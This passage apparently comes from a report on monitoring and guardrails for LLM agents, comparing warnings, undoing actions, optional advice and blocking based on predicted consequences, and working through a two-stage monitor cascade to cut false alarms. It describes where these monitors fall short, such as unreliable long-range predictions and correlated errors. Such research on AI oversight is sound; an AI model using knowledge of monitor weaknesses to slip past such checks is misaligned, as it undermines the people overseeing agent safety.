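An advantage of the first response is that the agent doesn't notice it. In tests by Vasudev and colleagues, warnings harmed MiniMax-M2.1 about as much as undoing its actions did, even though a warning might seem almost as mild as the first response.

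Advice that the agent can ignore may also do little good. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave four agents access to a model that predicted the consequences of their actions. In office-style digital tasks, optional advice changed the agents' safety scores by −3.4 to +2.6 points out of 100. When the software blocked actions predicted to be unsafe, all four agents' scores rose, by 3 to 10 points. But blocking used about six times as many tokens as working without predictions, and one agent's task completion score fell by 8 points. In simulated household tasks, blocking increased the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe for only one of the four agents.

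Some of the benefit of blocking did not depend on good predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions' content with irrelevant text, one agent's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. An agent that does less has fewer chances to do harm, so a test of early warnings should report completed work as well as safety. The predictions were also less reliable further ahead, and several models missed many more risks beyond the next action.

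Checking flagged runs with a second monitor can also make the base-rate problem more manageable. Suppose the company passes the 11,900 or so runs flagged at the *SafetyDrift* rates to a language model with the recall and false positive rate that GPT-4.1-mini had in section 1 (95.4% and 5.6%). If the two monitors' errors were independent, about 90 harmful runs and 660 harmless ones would remain, so people would have 750 runs to check and 12% of the alerts would be correct. In practice, both monitors may wrongly flag some of the same harmless runs, so more false alarms would probably remain. Gao suggests that activation classifiers, which take little compute, could serve as the first stage of such a system, but did not measure the burden of reviews or interruptions.
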